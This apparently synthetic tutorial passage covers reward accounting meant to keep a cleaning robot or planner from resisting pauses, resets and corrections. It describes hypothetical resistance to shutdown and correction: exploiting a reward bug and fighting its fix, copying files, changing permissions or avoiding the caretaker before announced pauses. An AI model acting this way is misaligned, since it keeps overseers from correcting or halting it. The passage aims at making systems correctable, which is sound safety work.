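Compensation works only if staff know exactly what the robot would have earned. Leaving the paused steps out of the calculation is simpler, because the robot continues with the same expected return as before.

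The pause should not affect the selector either. Suppose the selector uses average rewards, and the robot has made ten workshop trips at 15 cans each. If staff interrupt five more trips and the program records each as 0, the average falls to 10, the same as the canteen's. The program should mark these trips as interrupted and leave them out of the average. But if staff interrupt trips to prevent accidents, leaving those trips out makes a dangerous goal look safe. Staff should take that goal off the permitted list until they have fixed the danger.

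If a planner scores its plans by the stored total, the designer should make it count only future rewards before a reset, because compensating it for the reset would undo the reset. Staff should also check that the reset does not steer the planner towards goals that yield less reward.

Neutral accounting weakens a learner's incentive to resist an intervention but does not remove it, so the learner must still be unable to block the intervention. If an exploit yields 20 reward per trip and honest work yields 10, a planner that seeks reward loses by any correction that ends the exploit, and compensating it would mean rewarding the exploit. A planner that has learned to care about clean floors may resist a pause even if its reward stays the same, because litter will build up while it is off.

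Staff can test how well the accounting removes the robot's reason to resist pauses by announcing some harmless pauses in advance and keeping others secret. If the robot makes extra copies of its files, changes its permissions or avoids the caretaker only before the announced pauses, it still has a reason to resist them.
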